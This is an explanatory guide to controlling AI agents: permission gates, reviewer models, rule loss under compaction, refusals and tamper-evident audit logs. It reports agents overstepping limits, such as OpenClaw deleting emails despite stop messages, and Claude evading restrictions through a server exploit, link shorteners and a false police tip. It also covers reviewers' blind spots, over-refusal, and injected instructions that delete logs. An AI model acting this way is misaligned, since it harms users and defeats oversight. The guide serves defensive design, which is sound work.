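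Seeing tool outputs helped reviewers most with job cancellations. A cancellation command contains only a job number, so a reviewer that knows the rule but not the job's owner can't apply it. When the limits were stated, the reviewers missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them.

Removing tool results, as Claude Code does, therefore has a drawback. But Yang and colleagues put no hostile text in the reviewer's input, so their test doesn't measure what Anthropic gains by removing the results. A sensible compromise would be for the harness to look up the owner itself and give the reviewer only that fact instead of the tool results. The researchers didn't test this arrangement, because whenever they gave the reviewer ownership details, they also gave it the tool results.

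Even a reviewer that sees the full conversation can miss a command's side effects. Wu and colleagues describe two tasks in which auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also replaced a source file with a comment, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox and reports the changes, blocked both. The agent then completed the tasks safely, in one case by copying the files itself. The typical report was under a kilobyte, and the reviewer took about as long to decide with a report as without one.

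A reviewer also needs current information about permissions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether such checks respect authorization, uses the example of a refund that an agent may issue while it has the user's authority but not after the user withdraws it. The operation is identical in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell from the call whether the refund is authorized. The harness has to supply that information from the company's records.

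### Auto mode as the default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, including when a customer uses Claude through another cloud provider. Manual mode is still the default for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law and for automated runs.

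Anthropic says its August data apply specifically to Claude Code, but the rollout also covers other apps. Mistakes there, such as a wrongly sent email, may be harder to undo.

Anthropic measured the reviewer's error rates in March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic is moving the review onto its own servers. If the server returns no decision, Claude Code denies the action.

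OpenAI has been more cautious. Its guide to permission modes recommends that users start with Codex asking for approval, and users must enable Auto-review in the desktop app's settings before they can select it. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* calls the option "Approve for me". The checks are free for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account.

A stronger reviewer model doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognizing risk and the user's intent. But when Yang and colleagues gave Codex's recorded requests to a stronger OpenAI model, it approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual model approved 77.

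In their test of Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer in Claude Code, the model refused every request for a reasoned check. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false blocks on 224 legitimate actions from other tasks rose from 23 to 134. Anyone who changes the reviewer model should therefore measure false blocks as well as misses.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

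Defenders of fixed rules object that a reviewer model offers no guarantee. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can give different answers to the same input. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16. Trębacz and colleagues accept this point and write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

Fixed rules often check how an action is written rather than what it does. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push" won't match the same operation written slightly differently. A reviewer model can recognize both versions. It can also consider whether an instruction to "clean up the PR" covers a particular deletion, which no exact test can decide.

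Yang and colleagues found that stating the limits made the reviewers far more accurate, so clear rules are valuable even when a model applies them. But the limits concerned the owner, the project and the environment, and ordinary code could check all of these exactly if it had a reliable way to look them up. A company that can state a limit this precisely has little reason to let a model apply it with an 8% miss rate.

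Another objection is that the agent and its reviewer may share blind spots. If both come from the same developer, they may misread a vague request in the same way, and the reviewer's agreement then adds little assurance. In Yang and colleagues' test, each product's agent and reviewer came from the same company, and Qwen Code used the same model for both.

A reviewer from another company might help, but the evidence isn't strong. In the common procedure, every model missed at least 29% of the out-of-scope actions with the original requests, because none of them could know an unstated rule. Agents from different developers also overreach in similar ways. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file that was outside their task.

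Anthropic's 17% miss rate already includes some of this effect, because the reviewer was judging actions that Claude had actually proposed. Synthetic attacks measure it less well because they contain mistakes the agent might never make. Giving the reviewer different information can also make its errors more independent of the agent's, even when the two models are related, for example by withholding the agent's reasoning so that the reviewer can't be persuaded by it.

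Rules and a reviewer work better together. If either one can block an action, a dangerous action has to get past both, so adding a reviewer can only reduce misses and increase false blocks. In Claude Code, deny rules run before the reviewer and apply in every mode, including the one that turns off permission checks.

A second model can block a dangerous call only if no rule has already allowed it. A rule that allows a particular script also allows it to run with a destructive option, and that call never reaches the reviewer. Claude Code has a setting that suspends such rules and sends the commands to the reviewer. Even the reviewer's "hard" blocks are written instructions that a model interprets and can misapply, so a company that needs a guarantee needs a deny rule.

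*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three Anthropic customers combine these controls. Anthropic published the article, so it probably features satisfied customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Gusto, a business software company, sends tool calls through a proxy with narrow permissions, and one of its cloud engineers switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on live systems. At Garner Health, a manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

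The office assistant's company could keep its payment rules in code and have a reviewer handle instructions such as Monday's message about the missing boxes. If the reviewer misread that message, the company would pay a real supplier too early, but the code would still send any new account to the finance manager.

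## Keeping limits in force through a long session

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to go through her inbox and suggest which emails to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent, OpenClaw, was an open-source program that ran on her Mac mini and that she could message from her phone. It started deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation, in which she asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing. Over the next three minutes she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent keeps running commands. Yue ran to the computer and shut the program down.

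Yue blames compaction. She says the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. There may have been other causes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. It also says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

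Compaction can't easily explain why the stop messages had no effect, because they were the newest text in the session. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on.

### What a gate would have changed

A gate outside the model could have handled both failures. A rule that holds every deletion for approval would be stored in the gate's settings, and compaction rewrites only the text that the model reads. The gate would therefore still have held the deletions after the model lost Yue's instruction.

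Stopping the agent shouldn't depend on the model either. A stop button on Yue's phone could have triggered Ray's revocation rule, and the gate would then have blocked the next command whatever the model was doing.

The gate would have had to check shell commands, because the screenshot shows the agent using them to handle mail. A check on a separate mail tool would have missed them. The simplest protection would probably have been a credential that could read mail but not delete it, since Yue had asked only for suggestions.

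Afterwards the agent apologized and told Yue it had saved her instruction in its memory as a "hard rule". A memory entry is still text that the model has to see and follow, and it can disappear the same way a message can.

### How often compaction loses a rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often compaction makes agents break rules that they had been following. A test session went like this:

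1. The agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company.
2. It works through a long series of harmless tasks, and the harness compacts the session.
3. The user asks for something that the rule forbids. Software then checks whether the agent's tool call would have the forbidden effect.

Chen ran 1,323 sessions with seven models. When the rule stayed in full view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, because many of the tasks were ordinary requests that only a company rule prohibited.

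The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. Those totals include sessions in which Chen deliberately interfered with the summary, but the pattern was the same in 81 sessions with ordinary compaction. The summary dropped the rule in 63 of these, and the agent broke it in 40% of those 63.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke no rules in the main test, but in a separate test it broke them in 53% of sessions when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek. When GLM wrote the summaries, all three agents tested broke rules in 7% to 13% of sessions. A company that uses a cheaper model to write the summaries may therefore make its agent more likely to break rules, even if the agent's own model stays the same.

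Chen set tight word limits for the summaries, which raises the violation rates. At 300 words, summaries kept the rule 88% of the time and agents broke it in 7% of sessions. At 15 words, summaries kept it 23% of the time and agents broke it in 28% of sessions. Products that write longer summaries should lose fewer rules at each compaction, but a long session may go through several. In Chen's test, the violation rate reached 78% after four compactions.

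Some kinds of rule suffered much more than others. This table shows how far the violation rate rose after compaction, averaged over the seven models:

| Rule | Kind | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company rule | 67 |
| Don't email anyone outside the company | Company rule | 62 |
| Don't send status reports by email | Company rule | 43 |
| Don't buy anything over $100 | Company rule | 43 |
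| Use only the approved server region | Company rule | 33 |
| Don't delete live databases | Safety norm | 14 |
| Don't read secret login keys | Safety norm | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Don't turn off the audit log | Safety norm | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for company rules and 6 for safety norms. Developers train models to follow general safety norms, so a model may refuse to leak a social security number even without being told to. But that training can't cover a rule specific to one company, such as a $100 cap on purchases. A safety test that covers only the general norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

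Where the rule appeared also mattered. Chen gave three models the same company rules through different channels. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came in a user's message, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. Chen's harness did not compact that message.

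The office assistant's company can put its permanent rules in the system message. Monday's instruction not to pay Northfield until the missing boxes arrive is harder to keep in force because, like Yue's, it is given partway through the work.

Chen found the same failure in software that developers use to build agents. With DeepSeek-V4 as the model, violations reached 65% with a summarizing component in LangGraph, 95% with one from LangMem, and 100% with a component from Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the most recent messages. Each figure comes from 20 sessions. In the main benchmark, the only method that caused no violations always kept the oldest part of the conversation, which contained the rule. This method would not protect a rule added later in the conversation.

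### Putting the rules back

In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness keeps the rules in a separate store that compaction can't alter. After every compaction, the harness reinserts them into the conversation word for word and checks that they are still there.

In the main test, pinning brought violations back to zero for all seven models. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, a small addition to a session of 10,000 tokens or more. Pinning also didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was only part of the conversation.

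Pinning works only for a rule that software can find and quote, such as "Don't pay Northfield until the missing boxes arrive." It doesn't work for a preference the user has shown by rejecting three drafts in a row, because no sentence states that preference.

The model can also wrongly treat the rule as lifted. When a fake operator update appeared in the recent conversation, violations rose from zero to 17%. Marking the pinned rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced the rate only to 10%. According to Chen, the model cannot reliably distinguish a real operator from an impostor when both appear as text, so changes to a rule need to come through a separate channel. A gate can provide one. If the finance manager has to log in to change the payment policy, an impostor can't change it by sending the model a message in her name.

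A pinned rule can also last too long. If the boxes arrive on Wednesday and nobody removes the rule, the assistant will still refuse to pay Northfield on Friday. The harness should therefore store who set each temporary rule, what would end it and who may lift it.

A reviewer model that works from the compacted history can miss the same limits as the agent. The harness should give it the user's original messages from the log, or at least the pinned rules.

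Compaction can also make a permission look broader than it was. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary may merge facts with an approval, so nobody can tell what a person approved. Suppose the finance manager approves £1,840 to Northfield's usual account, and the summary records that she "approved the Northfield payment". An agent reading this later might apply the approval to the new account. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to the original evidence. For payments, the gate is safer if it ignores the summary and accepts only its own record of the approval.

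### Rules that fade while still in view

A model can stop following a rule that is still in its context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model investigated a simulated fault in a web application and, early on, read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report, which software checked against the rules.

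The clearest result came from Mistral Large 3, which followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. The sessions peaked at about 35,000 tokens, far below these models' context limits.

Gamage's main explanation is that the model gives the policy less weight as other text accumulates. The experiment can't rule out that models are instead imitating their own earlier replies, which are full of incident numbers but contain nothing to imitate where the model obeyed a prohibition. Either way, checking only whether the agent does what the rules require could mislead an operator. The office assistant might still put a reference number on every payment long after it has stopped following an instruction never to email the payroll file.

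The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. All eight rules concern wording or formatting, and Gamage hasn't tested whether rules about secrets or payments fade at the same rate. Only four of the models have rule-by-rule records, and the ban on bullet points was the only prohibition that clearly weakened in more than one of them. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. The models didn't always follow requirements either, since Qwen 3.5 often left out one of the required phrases from the start.

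Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral. By roughly those points, the models were already breaking the bullet-point rule half the time, so a company would want to repeat important rules much more often.

A model's own refusals also become less predictable in long sessions. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on harmful tasks accompanied by up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated or confusing text. GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5% of the tasks with no extra text and about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% with no extra text, but the paper gives its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in one place and half the starting level in another. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

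More refusals don't necessarily mean a safer model. GPT-4.1 nano's success on harmless tasks also fell by half, from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. By 100,000 tokens, performance had dropped by more than half in models whose makers advertise context windows of a million tokens or more. All four models are now old, and much of the added text was random, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform at work.

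A small share of the refusals came after the agent had started using its tools. A late refusal can leave a harmful task partly done, for example if the agent has already emailed a file. An exact rule in a gate applies the same way to the first call and the thousandth, so it is more dependable in a long session than the model or a person, whose attention to approval prompts also falls as the session goes on.

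### What should follow a refusal

When the gate refuses a call, the harness must either let the agent continue or stop it. Claude Code and Codex both return the reason for the refusal, which helps the agent look for an acceptable way to do the job. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds one after more than half of its denials. This also limits the harm from the reviewer's mistakes, since a wrongly blocked call usually leads to one retry instead of the loss of the whole session.

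OpenAI's Codex automatically stops after repeated denials, to make the agent less likely to find a way to game the reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Code stops after three denials in a row or 20 in total and passes the decision to the user. If the session is unattended, the harness ends it.

An agent doing legitimate work should rarely reach these limits. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured in March, it would take about 5,000 harmless tool calls for an agent to be wrongly refused 20 times. Three wrongful refusals in a row would be extremely rare if errors were independent, but they will cluster, because an agent whose legitimate action has been blocked will probably try something similar next. An assistant that runs for weeks could reach 20 refusals through errors alone, so the company using it might count refusals per task or per day instead.

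Sometimes the agent shouldn't get a second attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's test environments for models that aggressively probe their environment, try to escape or unexpectedly obtain internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The office assistant's company could match its response to what the agent tried to do:

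| Refused action | What the harness does next |
|---|---|
| Emailing the payroll file to a personal address | Returns the reason and lets the assistant continue with other work |
| Trying to send the same file by another route | Stops the task and asks the user |
| Changing the payment policy or turning off the log | Ends the session and alerts the finance manager |

### Agents that work around a restriction

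The harness can't assume an agent will respect a refusal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites and servers. In three, Claude got past a restriction or security barrier instead of stopping. It ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In the fourth, it submitted sensitive forms it should not have, including a false tip to the police.

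Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and much less serious than that of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had reported earlier. It is unclear how common the behavior is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of sessions it reviewed.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such actions. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, the software blocked every case in the report. Blocking cases Anthropic already knew about is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show how well the software would catch new ones.

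A gate can make workarounds harder if each refusal covers the effect of a call and not just the exact call. If the finance manager refuses a payment to the new Northfield account, the gate should block that account for the rest of the session, so that the agent can't get the payment through by splitting it in two or changing the payee's name. Similarly, a limit on which websites the agent may visit should apply to the address it finally reaches, not just the one in the original request. A network proxy can check the final address.

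The agent also needs an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished. A refusal message might read, "This account needs the finance manager's approval. Leave the invoice unpaid and list it in your report." If the harness counts an unpaid invoice as a valid outcome, the agent has less reason to look for another way to pay it.

### Permissions that outlive their conditions

Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant with a message waiting to be sent. If the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws approval, the assistant shouldn't send it, even though the message was acceptable when the assistant wrote it.

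Withdrawing approval has different effects depending on how far the action has progressed. For a supplier payment, the possibilities look like this:

| Stage when the manager withdraws approval | What can still stop the payment |
|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't requested it | The gate refuses the call |
| It is waiting in the five o'clock batch | The gate checks the approval again and removes the payment |
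| The bank has received the order | Only the bank can cancel it |
| The money has arrived | Nothing, so the company has to try to recover it |

Canceling the assistant's key to the bank at the third stage would prevent new orders but wouldn't cancel the one the bank already has. Similarly, removing the assistant's access to the payroll file stops it from opening the file again, but salaries may remain in its context window, its notes or a draft email. The company needs separate controls on those copies, such as the labels that information-flow control attaches to data.

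To make the second check possible, the harness can store each waiting action with the version of the permission that allowed it. Before the action runs, the gate compares that version with the current one. If the company has changed the permission, the gate evaluates the action again from the beginning.

A permission can also go out of date because a tool changes. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that keeps the same name and arguments but starts forwarding data to another company's service. Calls to it look the same as before, so anyone who updates a tool should check whether the existing permissions still cover what it does.

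### Retrying when nobody knows the outcome

If the assistant sends a £400 payment and the connection fails before the bank replies, Agenra would require a new approval before a second attempt. Software can also help prevent a double payment.

The usual method is to attach an identifier to the operation and use the same one for every attempt. A bank that supports this recognizes the second request as a repeat and doesn't pay again. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents complicate the method. An ordinary program repeats exactly the same request, but an agent may respond to a failure by changing the amount, splitting the payment or switching to another tool. If each new request gets a new identifier, the bank can't recognize the repeat.

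The harness should therefore create the identifier and base it on the payment's purpose. An identifier such as "Northfield invoice 3071" would stay the same however the assistant tried to pay the invoice, so the gate could refuse any other payment for it until someone found out what had happened to the first.

A payment with an unknown outcome also has to count towards spending limits. In the earlier example, the daily cap is £1,000 per payee. Suppose the assistant has paid a supplier £400, and a second £400 payment may or may not have gone through. The gate should treat £800 as spent, which leaves £200. If it assumed the second payment had failed, it would allow another £600, and the supplier could receive £1,400 in one day.

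Withdrawing the assistant's permission at this point blocks another attempt but doesn't show what happened to the first one. The harness has to check with the bank or wait for a statement, and keep the payment marked as uncertain until then.

### Handing work to other agents

An agent can start other agents, often called subagents, and give each a part of the job. Limits can then fail even if every agent follows its own rules. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two subagents and allows each to buy one, so together they can buy two.

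A limit shared by several agents requires one common record of what they have used, because separate allowances can't enforce it. The gate has to check that record and reserve part of the limit in a single step. Otherwise, two subagents could both see that one purchase remained and both go ahead. With a single step, the gate reserves the purchase for whichever subagent asks first and refuses the other.

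An agent should also never pass on more authority than it has. Some research systems that Zhou and Zhang survey build this rule into the credential. An agent can add restrictions to its token before handing it over, such as "only this supplier" or "only today", but the token's cryptography prevents anyone from widening its permissions. The restrictions may still be wrong, particularly if a language model chooses them.

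Withdrawing permission becomes harder once several agents share the work. A subagent may carry on after the main agent has changed its plan, and it may be working for more than one agent at once. *VERA*, one of the systems in the survey, keeps a map of who authorized whom. When someone withdraws an authorization, a shared subagent keeps its access only if another valid chain of permission still leads to it. The office assistant's stop button has to stop every subagent too. The easiest way to ensure this is to send all their calls through one gate that checks a single revocation record.

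Claude Code's auto mode runs checks when the main agent delegates a task to a subagent and again when the subagent returns its results. At delegation, the reviewer model checks whether the user's request covers the task and can block it. This check has to happen before the subagent starts because, inside the subagent's session, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message. A reviewer that saw only that session would treat the whole task as authorized by the user.

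Suppose the user asks the office assistant to find out why Northfield's invoices are late, and the assistant tells a subagent to "pay all overdue Northfield invoices". The subagent's reviewer would think the user wanted the payments. The reviewer at the handover can see both messages and notice that the user asked only for an explanation.

When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines everything it did, because the subagent may have read a planted instruction along the way. If the reviewer finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a security warning attached. This check adds to auto mode's review of the subagent's actions as they happen. It can't prevent what the subagent has already done, and it relies on the main agent to act on the warning. A company could instead have the harness withhold flagged results until a person has looked at them.

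## Recording what was done and on whose authority

On Friday, November 6, the office assistant pays Northfield Paper £1,480 for invoice 3071. Three weeks later the finance manager learns that Northfield had issued a £300 credit for damaged paper, so the company should have paid £1,180. She needs a record made at the time of the payment to find out what went wrong and whether it has happened with other suppliers.

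The record has to tell her what ran, with which arguments, at whose request, under which rule or approval, on what information and with what effect. It might look like this:

```
Record         4127
Time           2026-11-06 09:20:14, from the gate's clock
Agent          Office assistant (model version, harness version)
Call           transfer_money
Arguments      Northfield Paper, EXAMPLE-1107, 1480 GBP, invoice 3071
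Requested by   Finance manager, message 88: "Pay this week's invoices"
Decision       Allow: listed account, under £2,000 (policy version 14)
Approval       None required
Opened before  09:05  Supplier list
               09:11  Invoice 3071, outside email
               09:12  Credit note 12, outside email
Effect         Bank accepted the order at 09:20:16, ref. EXAMPLE-77310
Previous       Digest of record 4126
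```

She can now work backwards from the loss:

1. She finds the record from the reference on the bank statement. The bank received the same amount that the assistant requested, so nothing changed the payment on the way.
2. The gate applied its rule correctly. The account was on the list and the sum was under the limit, but version 14 of the policy had no rule about credits.
3. Nobody approved the payment, so she can rule out a careless click.
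4. The assistant had opened the credit note eight minutes earlier, so the email hadn't gone missing.
5. She searches for other payments that followed a credit note from the same supplier, and finds two more overpayments.

The company can then recover the money and add a rule that holds any payment to a supplier with an unused credit. It can do both without knowing why the assistant made the mistake.

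These facts all come from the gate, the harness or the bank, not from the assistant's description of its work. The version numbers matter because the company may have changed its policy since the payment. The Internet-Draft by Das includes version numbers for the policy, the agent's authority and any revocations, along with the kind of source the instruction came from.

In that design, the gate also saves its evidence before it authorizes the call. If the system crashes halfway through a payment, the log has a request with no recorded effect, so somebody knows to check with the bank. A harness that writes its records only after a call succeeds would have no trace of that payment.

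### Why a log isn't evidence of cause

Record 4127 shows that the assistant opened the credit note and then paid the full amount. The record would be the same whether the assistant overlooked the credit, lost it in a compaction summary, or followed a line in the invoice saying that credits apply to the next bill.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing what agents do. They distinguish links in a record by how anyone came to know them:

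| Basis for the link | Example from the overpayment | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness recorded it | The assistant opened the credit note at 09:12 | Anyone can check it against the log |
| A person or model inferred it later | The credit note had no effect on the amount | It depends on the test behind it |
| The agent stated it | "I left the credit for next month's bill" | It is the weakest evidence |

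The manager could ask the assistant why it ignored the credit, and it would probably give a plausible answer. But even the reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't show what computation produced the action. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. The order of events doesn't show what caused the action either, since an agent may read a document just before making a payment without using it.

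More detailed logging wouldn't help, because influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. To test it, someone has to change one thing and run the step again. For the overpayment, a test could go like this:

1. Restore the session as it was just before the payment, with the same model version, settings and documents.
2. Replace the payment tool with a stand-in, so that no money moves.
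3. Run the step twenty times without changing anything, since a model's answers vary.
4. Remove the line in the invoice about credits, and run the step twenty more times.
5. Compare the amounts that the assistant tries to pay.

If the agent requests £1,480 in nearly every unchanged run and £1,180 in most of the changed runs, the line about credits very likely caused the overpayment. If the amounts don't differ between the two sets, the manager can test another explanation, such as a summary that left out the credit note.

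AgenTracer, a system covered in the survey, uses such replays and deliberately inserted faults to identify which agent and step caused a failure. But if two documents would each have led to the same payment, removing one changes nothing, even though both may have influenced it. Each suspected cause also needs its own replays, and the company can't run them if the provider has retired the model.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend recording each step and spending the rest of the budget on being able to replay sessions, rather than on more detailed logs. Without replay, an auditor can reconstruct what happened but shouldn't claim that a particular document caused it. Similarly, when several agents share a job, a log can prove that a subagent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

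An auditor also has to distinguish what influenced a payment from what justified it. If the assistant's memory contains a false note that Northfield never honors its credits, the note could cause the overpayment without justifying it. The company therefore needs to record when the agent wrote each note and on what evidence, so that it can find the payments that may have been affected by any note that turns out to be false. None of the memory systems in the survey fully supports detecting conflicts between notes or checking them against evidence.

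Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of whether a record is complete, and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to effect. They may have missed some work, because they chose what to review by following citations from fifteen starting points. A log doesn't show what is missing from it, so they suggest running an agent in a test harness that records everything and comparing the ordinary log with that record.

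### Making changes to the log visible

A record is of little use if the agent, an intruder or an employee hiding a mistake can rewrite it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, instructions hidden in customer feedback lead an agent to send a database command that deletes the audit log. A misaligned agent could do the same in pursuit of its own goals, and Anthropic's published case studies include an agent altering records.

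AEGIS, the gateway that Yuan and colleagues built, makes changes detectable by linking each record to the one before it. With the copying step added, the method works like this:

1. The gate writes the record in a standard form and adds the digest of the previous record.
2. It computes a digest of the whole entry, using a standard function called SHA-256.
3. It signs the entry with a secret key that the agent can't reach.
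4. It sends a copy to storage where the agent can't write, preferably under someone else's control.
5. An auditor later recomputes every digest, checks the signatures and compares the result with the copy.

In symbols, where Hₙ is the digest of record n and the bar means joining two pieces of data:

Hₙ = SHA-256(recordₙ | Hₙ₋₁)

Suppose somebody changes £1,480 to £1,180 in record 4127 to hide the overpayment. The record's digest will no longer match the one stored in record 4128. To hide the mismatch, the forger would have to recompute and re-sign record 4128 and every later record.

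A forger who has the signing key can do that, which is why the outside copy matters. That copy can be very small. If the company emails the latest digest to its accountant every evening, nobody can rewrite an earlier day's records without producing a digest that differs from the accountant's. The emailed digest also shows whether anyone has deleted the newest records, which the chain alone can't show because it remains valid with its end cut off.

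A chain that passes these checks shows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records up to the last outside copy. But the records may have been wrong when the gate wrote them. If a faulty gate recorded the wrong approver, the chain would still pass.

The log's chain also can't reveal an action that was never logged. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its request straight to Railway, so a tool gateway's log would have had no entry for it, and the log's chain would still have passed every check. The company can look for such gaps by comparing its log with a record kept by somebody else. For example, a payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the log bypassed the gateway.

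Signed or tamper-evident logs still seem uncommon. Wang and colleagues found no mention of either feature in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they compared. Anyone reading those systems' logs has to trust whoever stores them, which is a problem when the auditor and the company under audit have different interests.

### Two common formats

A shared format lets an auditor read records from different products. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV, a standard since 2013, is a format for describing how something came to exist. Its three basic elements are entities, such as a document; activities, such as a payment; and agents, which include people and software. Standard relations connect these elements. In the overpayment, the transfer *used* invoice 3071, and the assistant *acted on behalf of* the finance manager. The second relation makes PROV well suited to recording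 authority.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, describes a job as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. The assistant's Friday session would be one trace, with a span for each request to the model and each tool call. The trace would show what ran, in what order and for how long. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model and the tool. At the end of 2025 the project still marked these conventions as in development, so the names could change between versions. The conventions also made it optional to record a tool's arguments and results, because these can contain sensitive data. If a company relied on the defaults, its log could show a transfer but not the amount.

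The two formats work well together. OpenTelemetry collects events as they happen, and PROV describes how they relate. The company would still have to define its own fields for the policy version, the rule and the exact approval. Wang and colleagues add relations that PROV lacks, to record whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim. These relations are judgments, unlike the times in a span, so a record should include who or what made them.

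### What the EU AI Act requires

The law requires some companies to keep records. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk, mainly by their use. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the same rule applies to them. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, evaluating workers, assessing a person's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. The high-risk category also includes safety components of some regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices.

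An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but using it to rank job applicants from their emails probably would. Narrow procedural tasks can be exempt, but not if the system profiles people.

The Act separates the duties of a provider, which develops the system or has it developed, from those of a deployer, which uses it at work:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
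| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. |
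| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. |

Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the retention period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain or mention tamper evidence. A log could satisfy it without linking a payment to the email that supplied the account number. Article 14 is more specific about the people overseeing a system, and mentions their tendency to rely too much on its output. An approval button that someone clicks without reading the request would therefore be a poor way to comply.

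As adopted, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026, to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2027, to regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, at the latest. Many guides still give the original dates, so a company should take its date from the current consolidated text of the Act.

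### Storage and privacy

The records themselves take up very little space, but storing everything the model saw can take up much more, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. If a session has fifty calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, it contains 100,000 tokens of new text. Saving the model's full input at every step would store about 2.55 million tokens, or 25 times as much. The harness can avoid this by storing each message or document once and referring to it in the records by its digest, and it can still rebuild the exact input for a replay.

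Privacy is harder to protect, because a detailed log of the assistant's work would contain supplier emails, account numbers and perhaps salaries in one place. If the company's IT contractor can read the log, the contractor could see salaries without opening the payroll file. The log therefore needs the same data labels as its sources, and restrictions at least as strict.

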